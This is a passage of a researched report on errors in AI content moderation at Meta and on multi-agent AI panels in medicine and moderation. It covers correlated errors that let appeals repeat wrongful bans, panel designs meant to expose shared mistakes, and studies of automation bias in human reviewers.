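In July 2026, The New York Times reported the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). Her Facebook and Instagram accounts had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta notified her that it had flagged them for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. According to Notebookcheck's article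 *Instagram*, Meta never told her which post was the problem.

In September, Meta closed Toronto resident Jasmine Ault's Instagram accounts and a Facebook profile she had kept for 20 years. She appealed, and within minutes she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. Only AI chatbots answered her, and they could not solve the problem. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts her interviews with Canadian news organisations.

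A rejection within minutes suggests, but does not prove, that no person examined the case. Hanson's rejection took a week, long enough for a person to have been involved. If people did reject these appeals, they may have relied too much on the earlier automated decision.

The lack of reasons is a problem whether a person or an AI decides the appeal. If Meta tells a user only that her account broke the rules, she cannot explain that a post was a joke, a quotation or a reclaimed slur. The second reviewer then has much the same information as the first and is more likely to repeat the same mistake. McConnell writes that the Oversight Board wants platforms to name the rule a user broke, let users give written reasons for an appeal, and tell them whether and how AI contributed to the decision.

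Other wrongful bans happen after an account is hacked. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* describes a similar case in Brazil. Meta has suspended the journalist Emília Bizzotto's Instagram account twice since December, after someone hacked it and allegedly used it to distribute illegal content.

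If hackers post illegal material from someone else's account, moderation models could correctly agree that it breaks the rules, but the ban would still punish the wrong person. Adding another model to read the same posts would not help, because the content does not show who posted it. The platform would need to check other evidence, such as login records.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. Similar complaints were common in 2025. Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* cites users whose requests for review got standard replies, almost all of them rejections. Meta denied that wrongful suspensions had increased. The complaints cannot show whether they had, because some of the people who complain did break the rules and many wrongly banned people never complain publicly.

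The Board's first case on an account ban, decided in June 2026, shows that the chain can also be too lenient. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had repeatedly threatened a female journalist with violence. Meta removed the posts and gave the account strikes, but banned it permanently only after the journalist contacted Meta's staff. The Board agreed with the ban. The journalist and Rodney both got results only after someone brought their cases directly to Meta's attention, which most users have no way to do.

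### Election-period errors in Brazil and the United States

Several prominent accounts faced restrictions during the autumn 2026 elections. On 10 October, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was limiting his reach and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Among other things, Meta's automatic translation had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into ones calling him "future president".

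The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. It also listed 17 measures for the court, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

Wallace reports that electoral prosecutors found Meta's explanation unconvincing because the errors varied by candidate. Random faults should not consistently hurt one side, so uneven errors could point to bias. However, Bolsonaro's campaign also said Meta had treated it unfairly, and Meta told the Guardian that most of the account takedowns in Brazil were to comply with court orders or electoral rules. To show whether the automated systems were biased, someone would have to count the wrongful restrictions on each side, leaving out those required by law.

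On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a national protest movement in the United States, for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action to encourage early voting. Meta first attributed the suspension to an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, it said that its network security systems had detected bursts of activity by an AI tool reading profiles and posts, and that its automated protections had wrongly taken the account down. A Senate candidate in Florida also lost access to a page because of what Meta called an error in its systems.

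Meta says the No Kings suspension came from a security system that reacted to patterns of activity, not from models that misread the movement's posts. The suspension is good evidence that automated enforcement can silence a political group at a critical time, but not that several AI moderators agreed on a wrong judgment.

### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts told the Times that the company's newer AI finds 10% more violations than its human reviewers, with 13% fewer errors. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised.

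The second point is a fair defence of the new systems, since the five bans are not evidence that those systems work badly. But it explains only who imposed the bans, not why the appeals failed, which matters more for judging whether a second review catches the first system's mistakes.

Several Meta employees are less confident in the change. In anonymous interviews published by the Guardian on 25 November, they described human teams that had lost half or two-thirds of their staff and AI systems that often removed harmless posts, particularly in languages other than English. One warned that automated systems can make mistakes on a greater scale because they work faster. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's reply, in which the company repeated the 13% and 10% figures and described them as averages from its latest tests.

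The employees and Meta could both be right. If human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, a system that makes 13% fewer would make 870. But it would make more mistakes in total than the reviewers did once it handled over about 15% more decisions.

An average can also hide large differences between languages. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and its new ones cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. But a system can process posts in a language without judging them accurately. Sabadin and colleagues found that several multilingual moderation systems performed near chance in Arabic.

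Some of Meta's other results are more impressive. In early tests, its AI found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also stopped an account theft by linking a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which looks harmless to a reviewer on its own. AI moderators can also spare people from looking at disturbing material all day. These are good reasons to use AI for some of the work, even if it makes some of the same errors as the systems around it.

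Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. This tests average quality reasonably well, but it would count a mistake as correct if the reviewers made it too. Meta has not published the test data or the results for each language. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs urged the company to share its results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

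Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in one quarter of 2025. This figure is not comparable to its earlier estimate of one or two mistakes in every ten removals, because it is a share of everything posted rather than of removals. If users posted 200 billion items and Meta removed 300 million, 15% of them wrongly, the 45 million wrongful removals would be only about 0.02% of everything posted.

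### Why overall accuracy is the wrong test for appeals

Appeals have a similar problem. They are meant to find the first system's mistakes, so the most important figure is the share of those mistakes that the appeal system repeats. The appeal system can have a low error rate over all appeals even if it repeats every one of those mistakes.

Suppose a platform's moderation system wrongly bans 1,000 people and they all appeal. If the appeal reviewer, whether a person or a model, errs on 5% of cases and its errors are independent of the first system's, 50 wrongful bans remain. If it repeats half of the first system's mistakes, 500 remain.

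The platform may not notice the difference, because people it banned for good reason also appeal. In the table, they file 9,000 of the 10,000 appeals.

| Appeal system | Wrongful bans left standing | Justified bans lifted | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently on 5% of cases | 50 | 450 | 5% |
| Repeats half of the first system's mistakes and makes no others | 500 | 0 | 5% |
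| Rejects every appeal | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |

The systems in the top two rows have the same overall error rate, but one leaves ten times as many innocent people banned. A system that rejected every appeal without reading it would still be right 90% of the time. A reviewer that makes 13% fewer mistakes than a person could still be worse at appeals if it shares more of its mistakes with the first system.

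The formula for joint errors gives a sense of how much repetition to expect. If two systems would each err on a share p of the same accounts, and their error correlation is ρ, the second repeats this share of the first one's mistakes:

p + ρ(1 − p)

With p at 5%, a correlation of about 0.47 is enough for the appeal system to repeat half the mistakes. Chen found correlations of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between runs of one model, which would leave about 450 and 810 of the 1,000 wrongful bans in place. Chen's models answered multiple-choice questions rather than judging bans, so these numbers only illustrate the risk. They still suggest that a platform should be especially wary of using the same model for the original decision and the appeal.

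### Software faults and repeated misjudgments

A software fault can cause many wrongful bans without several models agreeing. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, July 2026) reports that a fault may have caused around 8,200 wrongful bans on Discord, a chat service. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives.

A bug can get a user banned even though no model judged that they broke a rule, for instance by attaching a verdict to the wrong account. Engineers can then fix the code and reverse the bans without debating what the rules mean. But if the removal and appeal models both misread a dialect, every program may be working as designed, and the same users will keep losing posts and appeals until someone changes the models or how the platform uses them.

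The cases at Meta show that automated systems made serious mistakes and that appeals sometimes failed to correct them. It is unclear from these cases how often the first and second systems misjudged the same case, because hacked accounts, missing information, software faults and careless human review can all produce the same result for the user. Neither Meta's integrity reports nor its description of its testing gives a rate of joint errors.

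The share of appeals that succeed does not measure how often an appeal system upholds wrongful bans. If only 5% succeed, almost all the original bans may have been correct, or the appeal system may have repeated most of the mistakes. To find out which, a platform could draw a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, and have human reviewers who have not seen the earlier verdicts decide which were wrongful. It could then run those wrongful bans through its appeal system and count how many the system upholds.

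## Panel designs meant to expose shared errors

Developers have proposed several panel designs to stop AI systems from agreeing on a wrong answer. Some make the members more likely to disagree, and others treat disagreement as a warning. Most beat an ordinary panel in at least one test, but they differ in what they do when every member makes the same mistake.

### Mixing model families

A developer can build a panel from different companies' models instead of copies of one model. This should help expose mistakes that come from one company's training data or tuning, but not mistakes that most models share.

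In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three "doctor" agents discuss each case under a supervisor and produce a ranked list of diseases. One panel combined OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of the other panels used three copies of one of these models. On a set of rare-disease cases, the mixed panel ranked the right disease first 39.3% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best panel of copies and 37.6% for Gemini alone. On 165 complex case reports, the mixed panel scored 36.4% and the best panel of copies 35.8%, a difference of one case.

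The mixed panel had a larger lead when the right disease could appear anywhere in the top ten, finding 61.4% of the rare diseases compared with 57.1% for the best panel of copies of one model. A panel that lists ten diseases can include one that only a single model suggested, without having to choose one model's answer over another's.

Discussion also led the mixed panel to miss some diagnoses. In 7% to 14% of cases on three of the four datasets, the panel missed a disease that a comparison system had found. Yuan and colleagues attribute these misses to several agents settling on the same wrong idea. The panel still gained more diagnoses than it lost.

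Every panel had o4-mini as its supervisor, so even the panel of Gemini copies included a model from another company. This makes the comparison between single-company and mixed-company panels less clear. On the complex case reports, Gemini scored 20.0% alone but 33.9% as a panel of copies, close to the 32.1% that o4-mini scored alone. Much of that improvement may have come from the supervisor.

Findings by Gorbett and colleagues help explain why mixing model families often helps so little. In their tests, models from different families had less correlated errors than models from the same family, but they accepted the same false claims almost as often. About half of these joint mistakes were the overlap expected by chance given how often each model erred, and a lower correlation reduces only the other half.

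Individual pairs differed far more, with both models accepting the same false claim from 0.5% to 29% of the time. A hospital would therefore learn more by testing candidate pairs on its own past cases than by checking that the models have different makers.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Counting shared errors normally requires cases with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that works without them. They ask two models whether a claim is true and, separately, whether its opposite is true. Only one can be true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. If both models accept both claims, they share that error.

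One of their pairs consists of the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs like this and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, and the check detects the contradiction. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. The check therefore shows that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs, when the real figure is 10%.

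In tests on four datasets, the check caught between 71% and 98% of the false claims that both models accepted. But the models tended to answer yes too often, which makes contradictions more common. After the researchers corrected for this, the check caught 30% to 78%.

Checking whether a model contradicts itself on opposite statements misses consistent errors, which are the most worrying in practice. Two models that overlook a collapsed lung may both accept "the lungs are fully expanded" and reject "one lung has collapsed". Training a model to answer such pairs consistently makes the check even less useful, because the model's remaining errors no longer appear as contradictions. In moderation, accepting both "this post breaks the rule" and "this post follows the rule" does not prove an error if the rule is vague, because people can reasonably defend either answer.

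The check doesn't need diagnosed cases, so a hospital could use it to compare pairs of models before buying them. A pair that often shares contradictions is clearly unsafe, but two models may still share many errors even if the check finds no shared contradictions.

### An agent told to dissent

Some panels include an agent whose job is to object, such as Dr. Challenger in MAI-DxO. Wang and colleagues, who measured how often medical panels agree without real discussion, designed a more elaborate version called the Catfish Agent. The name comes from a story that putting a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps the sardines moving.

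A moderator agent first rates the difficulty of the question, which determines how much freedom the Catfish Agent has:

- On a basic question, the moderator answers alone. The Catfish Agent reviews its reasoning and comments if it finds a gap.
- On an intermediate question, several specialist agents answer before the Catfish Agent joins in. It then watches for weak reasons and overlooked diagnoses.
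- On an advanced question, several teams work in turn. The Catfish Agent chooses its own specialty, and a team has to respond to its objections before passing on a report.

The Catfish Agent also adjusts its tone. It responds with a gentle question when the other agents are moving towards a conclusion on thin evidence, and with a blunt challenge when they all agree quickly and uncritically. An intermediate discussion can end after two objections in a row change nothing.

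On difficult medical licensing questions, the design cut silent agreement to 17%, from more than 60% in the older panels, MedAgents and MDAgents. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, it answered 50% of these questions correctly, versus 43% for MedAgents and 36% for MDAgents. Across nine question sets and two underlying models, it beat both older panels in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied with one of them in the remaining comparison.

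Wang and colleagues also tested the panel with parts of the design removed. It scored 36% on the licensing questions without the Catfish Agent, 45% with a Catfish Agent that did not adjust its tone, and 50% with the full design. There were only about 100 questions, so the difference between the last two scores could easily be due to chance. The panel also beat older panels more consistently than it beat other methods. An automated search for better sequences of prompts got GPT-4o to 48% on the same questions, and to 38.4% on a set of general medical questions where the Catfish panel scored 28.8%.

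Testing on hard questions favours dissent, because an objection can do more good when the panel's first answer is usually wrong. Suppose that a dissenter corrects 30% of a panel's wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones. If the panel first gets 36 of 100 hard questions right, the dissenter corrects about 19 answers and spoils about four. If the panel first gets 90 of 100 ordinary questions right, the dissenter corrects three and spoils nine. A hospital sees many ordinary cases, so it would need to test the dissenter on those too.

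A developer can limit the damage by requiring evidence for each objection. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) tells its devil's advocate to reject a diagnosis only if it can give a specific counterargument grounded in the patient's notes, and otherwise to vote to keep it. A doctor can check such an objection against the notes, which is harder with a general warning that the panel may have overlooked something.

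Unlike most of the other designs, a dissenting agent can raise a challenge even when all the other agents agree. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, it ran on the same model as the agents it challenged, so it had the same blind spots. Dr. Challenger has this limitation too.

### Protecting a correct minority

Minority Sentinel, by He and colleagues, addresses a different failure, in which one agent is right but the other two outvote it. In their test, this happened in about a quarter of the debates that ended two to one.

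The system uses a set of decision trees, a simple statistical method rather than a language model, to decide from the debate log whether to overrule the majority. The trees use 22 features, such as whether the dissenter kept its position, whether it brought new arguments, and how often the agents endorsed each other's reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by rating the quality of the arguments without being given the right answer.

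Minority Sentinel overruled the majority 48 times, 39 of them correctly. The net gain of 30 correct answers raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.0%. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided for itself, it chose a correct minority answer over the majority's 70 times but rejected a correct majority answer 94 times.

The method worked best in mathematics, where it recovered the correct minority answer in 11 of 16 cases and overturned no correct majorities. A dissenter who finds a calculation error leaves clear evidence in the log. On common-sense questions, the method recovered only three of 54 correct minority answers and overturned two correct majorities. Diagnosis and moderation often depend on judgment, so they may be closer to the common-sense questions, but the researchers did not test either.

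The reported gain is also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose how readily the system should overrule the majority separately for each dataset, using the same predictions on which they then scored it. With one setting for all datasets, the gain fell to 1.1 points. A hospital would also need many past disputes with known outcomes to train such a system.

The larger limit is that Minority Sentinel acts only on split votes, and it did not change the panel's answers to the other 1,068 questions. On about 276 of the 1,754 questions, neither the majority nor a lone dissenter had the right answer at the end, so no rule for choosing between them could have helped.

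### Refusing to answer without enough votes

A panel can also decline to answer unless enough of its members agree. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 reports by heart surgeons and anaesthesiologists at two Philadelphia hospitals. Copies of a small Llama 3 model extracted three facts from each report: how much blood the heart pumps with each beat, how narrow the mitral valve is, and how badly it leaks. The researchers then raised the number of matching answers the panel needed before it could respond.

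As the threshold got stricter, a larger share of the panel's answers were right. The researchers plot the share of reports left unanswered but don't give the numbers, though a minimum can be calculated from their other figures. For the leaking valve, the best vote was right on 74% of all reports, and raising the threshold can remove correct answers but not add any. If 93% of the answers under a strict threshold were right, the panel answered at most 74 ÷ 93 = 80% of the reports and left at least 20% unanswered.

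| Fact to extract | One model's accuracy | Share of answers that were right under a strict threshold | Minimum share left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pumped per beat | 94% | 98% | 4% |
| Narrowing of the valve | 85% | 94% | 5% |
| Leaking of the valve | 70% | 93% | 20% |

This tradeoff can make sense for a hospital if a person handles the unanswered reports. But the task was to find facts in a written report, and those are easier to check than a diagnosis.

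Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues also explain when the method fails. They distinguish questions that bewilder a model, so that its copies give many different wrong answers, from questions that deceive it, so that most copies choose the same plausible wrong answer. Suppose a panel of ten copies answers only if at least nine agree. On a bewildering question, where each copy has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong answers are scattered, the panel almost never answers. On a deceptive question, where each copy has a 90% chance of choosing one particular wrong answer, the panel gives that answer 74% of the time. An easy question, where each copy has a 90% chance of being right, would produce the same pattern of votes.

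Thresholds work even less well after the agents consult each other. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer medical exam questions, read a summary of all three analyses and vote again. They tested how well the first and second votes each identified wrong final answers.

One measure of how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance would score 50%. The votes before discussion scored 62% to 69%, depending on the model and the exam, and the votes after discussion scored 54% to 57%. The score also dropped when the three agents were different models.

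The reason is that dissenters tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. When only the dissenter was right, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. On the American exam questions, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% if they had first split two to one.

With the model Qwen3-32B, 16.7% of the panel's final answers to the American questions were wrong. If the panel passed the fifth of questions with the least agreement after discussion to a doctor, 15.5% of the remaining answers were wrong. If it selected the fifth using the votes from before discussion, 10.2% were wrong. A hospital that runs a panel should therefore keep the votes from before discussion and base its threshold for passing questions to a doctor on them.

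However, even agents that agreed from the start and stayed unanimous were wrong 6% to 19% of the time. A threshold on either set of votes would let all of those wrong answers through.

### Using disagreement to call in a person

In content moderation, a split vote may mean that the rule or its application is disputed, so a platform may want a person to decide. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Escalate* that the platform should look at the agents' reasons as well as their verdicts.

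Researchers gave each of five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano a different priority: preventing harm, considering context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression or following the law. Each copy read the same 1,000 posts, voted to keep or remove each one, and explained why. A program converted the explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The researchers counted a verdict as shared if at least four of the five copies agreed on it.

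This produces four patterns. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), Wawer and Chudziak had attached an action to each pattern and tried the method on a smaller sample of 600 posts. The table shows how much human annotators disagreed about the posts in each group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasons and verdicts | Proposed action | Human disagreement, 600 posts | Human disagreement, 1,000 posts |
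|---|---|---|---|
| Different reasons, same verdict | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations | 0.351 (118 posts) | 0.34 (197 posts) |
| Similar reasons, same verdict | Decide automatically | 0.638 (24 posts) | 0.59 (41 posts) |
| Different reasons, different verdicts | Seek more context | 0.751 (382 posts) | 0.73 (635 posts) |
| Similar reasons, different verdicts | Send to a person | 0.782 (76 posts) | 0.81 (127 posts) |

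The last row supports the idea that similar reasons with different verdicts can signal a conflict of values. In one such case, a post complained that "these people" were "destroying everything we built". The agents noticed the same things, including its degrading language and political context. But those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. The annotators were also sharply divided, though possibly only because they were unsure who "these people" were.

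The rule for posts where the agents reach the same verdict for similar reasons does much worse. People disagreed about these posts far more than about those where the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons, yet Wawer and Chudziak treat agreement for similar reasons as the easiest case for automation. If a platform wants people to decide contested posts, this rule would keep many of those posts from human reviewers.

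One likely explanation is that all five agents run on the same model, so when they give similar reasons, they may be repeating one reading of the post despite their different instructions. A verdict has stronger support when the agents reach it for different reasons, because it then holds up from several points of view.

The exact figures are uncertain because these groups are small and the two samples, which came from the same collection of posts, may overlap. Human disagreement does not prove that the agents' verdict was wrong, since a written rule may settle a case on which people disagree. But the results do not support a platform treating similar reasons as extra evidence that a verdict is safe.

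The full method predicted human disagreement better than counting votes did, scoring 72% compared with 66% on the same coin-toss measure. When all five agents had the same instructions, it no longer did better than simply measuring how far their explanations differed. Role instructions cannot give copies of a model new facts, but they can make each copy weigh values differently, which is more useful in moderation than in diagnosis.

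The agents reached a shared verdict on only 238 of the 1,000 posts, so the other 762 would have needed more context or a human reviewer. The researchers had deliberately balanced the mix of posts, so an ordinary stream would probably contain fewer disputes.

### Agents informed about a community

Moderators often miss implied insults because they don't know the history or stereotype behind them. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) tried to give an AI moderator that background in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*.

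In one design, a moderator agent reads a post, along with the name of the group it concerns, and labels it hateful, not hateful or unsure. It can then consult a community agent, which the system creates by searching Wikipedia for information about the group. For a post that calls for America to return to how the South used to be, the search finds pages on slavery and racial segregation. The community agent interprets the post using these pages, and the moderator combines that interpretation with its own to make a decision.

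The researchers tested the design on about 100 ToxiGen posts for each of six groups, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every agent. It caught 75% of the hateful posts on average. The same model working alone caught 42% with a plain prompt, 51% when the prompt included examples, and 59% when it had to reason step by step. The design wrongly flagged only about 3% of the harmless posts, so the improvement did not come from flagging everything.

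For posts about LGBTQ people, the design caught 77% of the hate, compared with 59% for the best single prompt. For posts about Black people, it caught 80%, slightly less than the 82% that two of the single prompts caught.

When Gajewska and colleagues ran the moderator without its advisers, it caught none of the hateful posts about LGBTQ people. This result probably overstates the advisers' value, because the same model caught 43% of those posts with a plain prompt. The moderator may have done worse because it could answer "unsure" instead of choosing a label. Comparing the advised moderator with the single prompts is therefore fairer.

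The community agents bring in outside text, which most of the other designs do not. But they run on the same model as the moderator, and a Wikipedia article about a group is a poor substitute for its members' views. The article may explain the history of a slur without showing how friends use it today. A system that misidentifies the group would also consult the wrong agent.

The moderator consults an adviser only when its confidence is low, so a coded insult that it confidently classifies as harmless stays up. The system also missed insults that sounded like plain statements of fact, such as a remark that most of the people cleaning a cinema are Asian.

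### Which designs can catch a unanimous error

The designs react differently when every member of a panel makes the same mistake:

| Design | What makes it act | What happens to a unanimous error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed model families | Used on every case | It may become less common, but the panel still accepts it |
| Claim and opposite | Used on every case | The check catches it only if the models contradict themselves |
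| Catfish Agent | Weak reasons or quick agreement | The agent may question it if the model knows a better answer |
| Minority Sentinel | A split vote | The system does not examine it |
| Vote threshold | Too few matching votes | The panel gives the answer |
| Reasons and verdicts | Different verdicts | The platform acts on it automatically |
| Community agents | The moderator's own doubt | Nobody is consulted if the moderator is confident |

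In the invented example, three copies of one model diagnosed lung cancer in a patient who had tuberculosis. Because all three agreed, a vote threshold would accept the diagnosis, and Minority Sentinel would have no dissenting answer to protect. A Catfish Agent might ask whether an infection could explain the scan. But if the agents then only reread the same scan with the same model, they would probably reach the same conclusion. If they ordered a test of the patient's sputum, the result could prove them wrong.

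Zhu and colleagues similarly advise doctors who use these panels to treat a later agent's agreement as real support only if that agent goes back to the source material and adds evidence, identifies missing information or challenges an unsupported claim. An agent that restates the first diagnosis adds little, whatever its specialty.

New evidence helps only if it is relevant to the mistake. The radiologist's notes greatly improved the models' answers to radiology questions, but the radiologist already knew the right option. Ordinary retrieved passages helped much less. For the woman who used a reclaimed slur in a post about Pride, the useful evidence would be her own explanation or the view of people who use the word that way. Another model reading only the same sentence might repeat the misunderstanding.

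No hospital can order extra tests for every case on which its models agree, so it needs a way to choose among them. Gorbett and colleagues tried ranking agreed claims by the uncertainty measured in the models' internal activity. Of the most uncertain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. The ranking would help a reviewer find more errors in the same amount of time, but companies that sell closed models seldom give customers access to the internal activity it requires. It would also miss errors the models are confident about. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of agreed cases against evidence the panel did not have.

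## Human review when the AI systems agree

Many safeguards bring in a person only when the AI systems disagree. Siam and colleagues, for example, propose that experts review the X-rays on which their two models disagree. Under such a rule, nobody checks an error that the systems share. A hospital or platform can also have people review cases where the systems agree, but the reviewers usually see the systems' answer before they decide. People tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias.

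### What makes a review independent

To add an independent check, a reviewer has to form her own view from the original case instead of the panel's summary. She also needs evidence that could prove the panel wrong, time to examine it, and the authority to overrule the panel.

In the invented tuberculosis case, a radiologist who reads only the three agents' report starts from their description of a tumour. If she checks the scan and the patient's history herself, she may notice weeks of night sweats and order a sputum test. But she will probably skip these checks if she has two minutes per patient, or if the hospital asks her to justify every disagreement with the panel.

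*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out that official guidance calls for human oversight of clinical AI but seldom specifies at which step people should check it, or how a hospital can find out whether these checks catch mistakes.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another 2023 study,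 by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

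| Recommendations | Diagnostic reasoning score | Right diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| All free of errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in first-choice diagnoses was 18 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those three cases was about 37 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than believing bad advice.

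Studies that record each doctor's answer before and after the advice can separate the two. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed diseases of the voice box, first alone and later with a model's help. When the model was wrong, 28 of 264 assessments (10.6%) changed from right to wrong and five changed from wrong to right. When it was right, 94 of 536 improved and 15 got worse. Overall, more assessments improved than got worse.

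*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's mistakes misled pathologists about one time in ten, much as in the voice-box study. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its mistake in 12 of those. That is only 0.2% of all observations, mostly because the model was rarely wrong.

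*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

Doctors may also challenge a system less as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined an AI system that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists' disagreement with it fell sharply in the first two years and then levelled off. They may have learned that the system was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as closely.

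### What unanimity adds

These studies gave doctors advice from a single AI system. The experiments on agreement among several AI opinions tested lay people, so any claim about how a unanimous panel affects doctors is an inference.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 crowd workers predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. The workers first answered alone, then read advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answers. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right 70% of the time. The table shows the results for panels of three.

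| Task | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous panel | Same, split panel | Switched to a right majority answer: unanimous panel | Same, split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Unanimity made people more likely to follow the AIs' advice, whether it was good or bad. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with a split majority agreed with at least one AI. In panels of five, a single dissenting AI made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer in two of the three tasks. After a three-to-two split, people were no more accurate than before they read the advice.

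Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose which panels agreed, and unanimous panels were also more accurate, so it was partly reasonable to follow them more often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated agreement from accuracy in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and showed them an overall verdict from GPT-5.1. Half also saw two separate verdicts from the same model, one based on photographs and one on the car's specifications. They chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

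Agreement therefore did not indicate accuracy, but people who saw it were still more likely to accept the model's advice. When the two verdicts agreed, participants who could see this overruled 25.0% of the model's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw only the overall verdict. They also followed correct advice more often (80.0% versus 70.8%). Seeing disagreement made almost no difference. The results for wrong advice with agreement come from only eight cars, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

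Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, randomly varied how often a second opinion agreed with an AI's verdict on film reviews. Second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. The results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

### Moderators who see the AI's verdict first

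The experiments closest to content moderation also tested ordinary people. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Carton and colleagues in which people looked for toxic posts with a classifier's help. Explanations of its verdicts that pointed to features of the posts did not make people more accurate. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people judged whether reviews were deceptive. They followed a model's mistakes less often when they also read an argument against its verdict, and their overall accuracy did not fall significantly.

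Neither result shows how professional moderators behave under a quota. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes automation bias to how people divide their limited attention. If that is right, a faster queue should make the bias worse, because accepting a label takes less attention than investigating a post.

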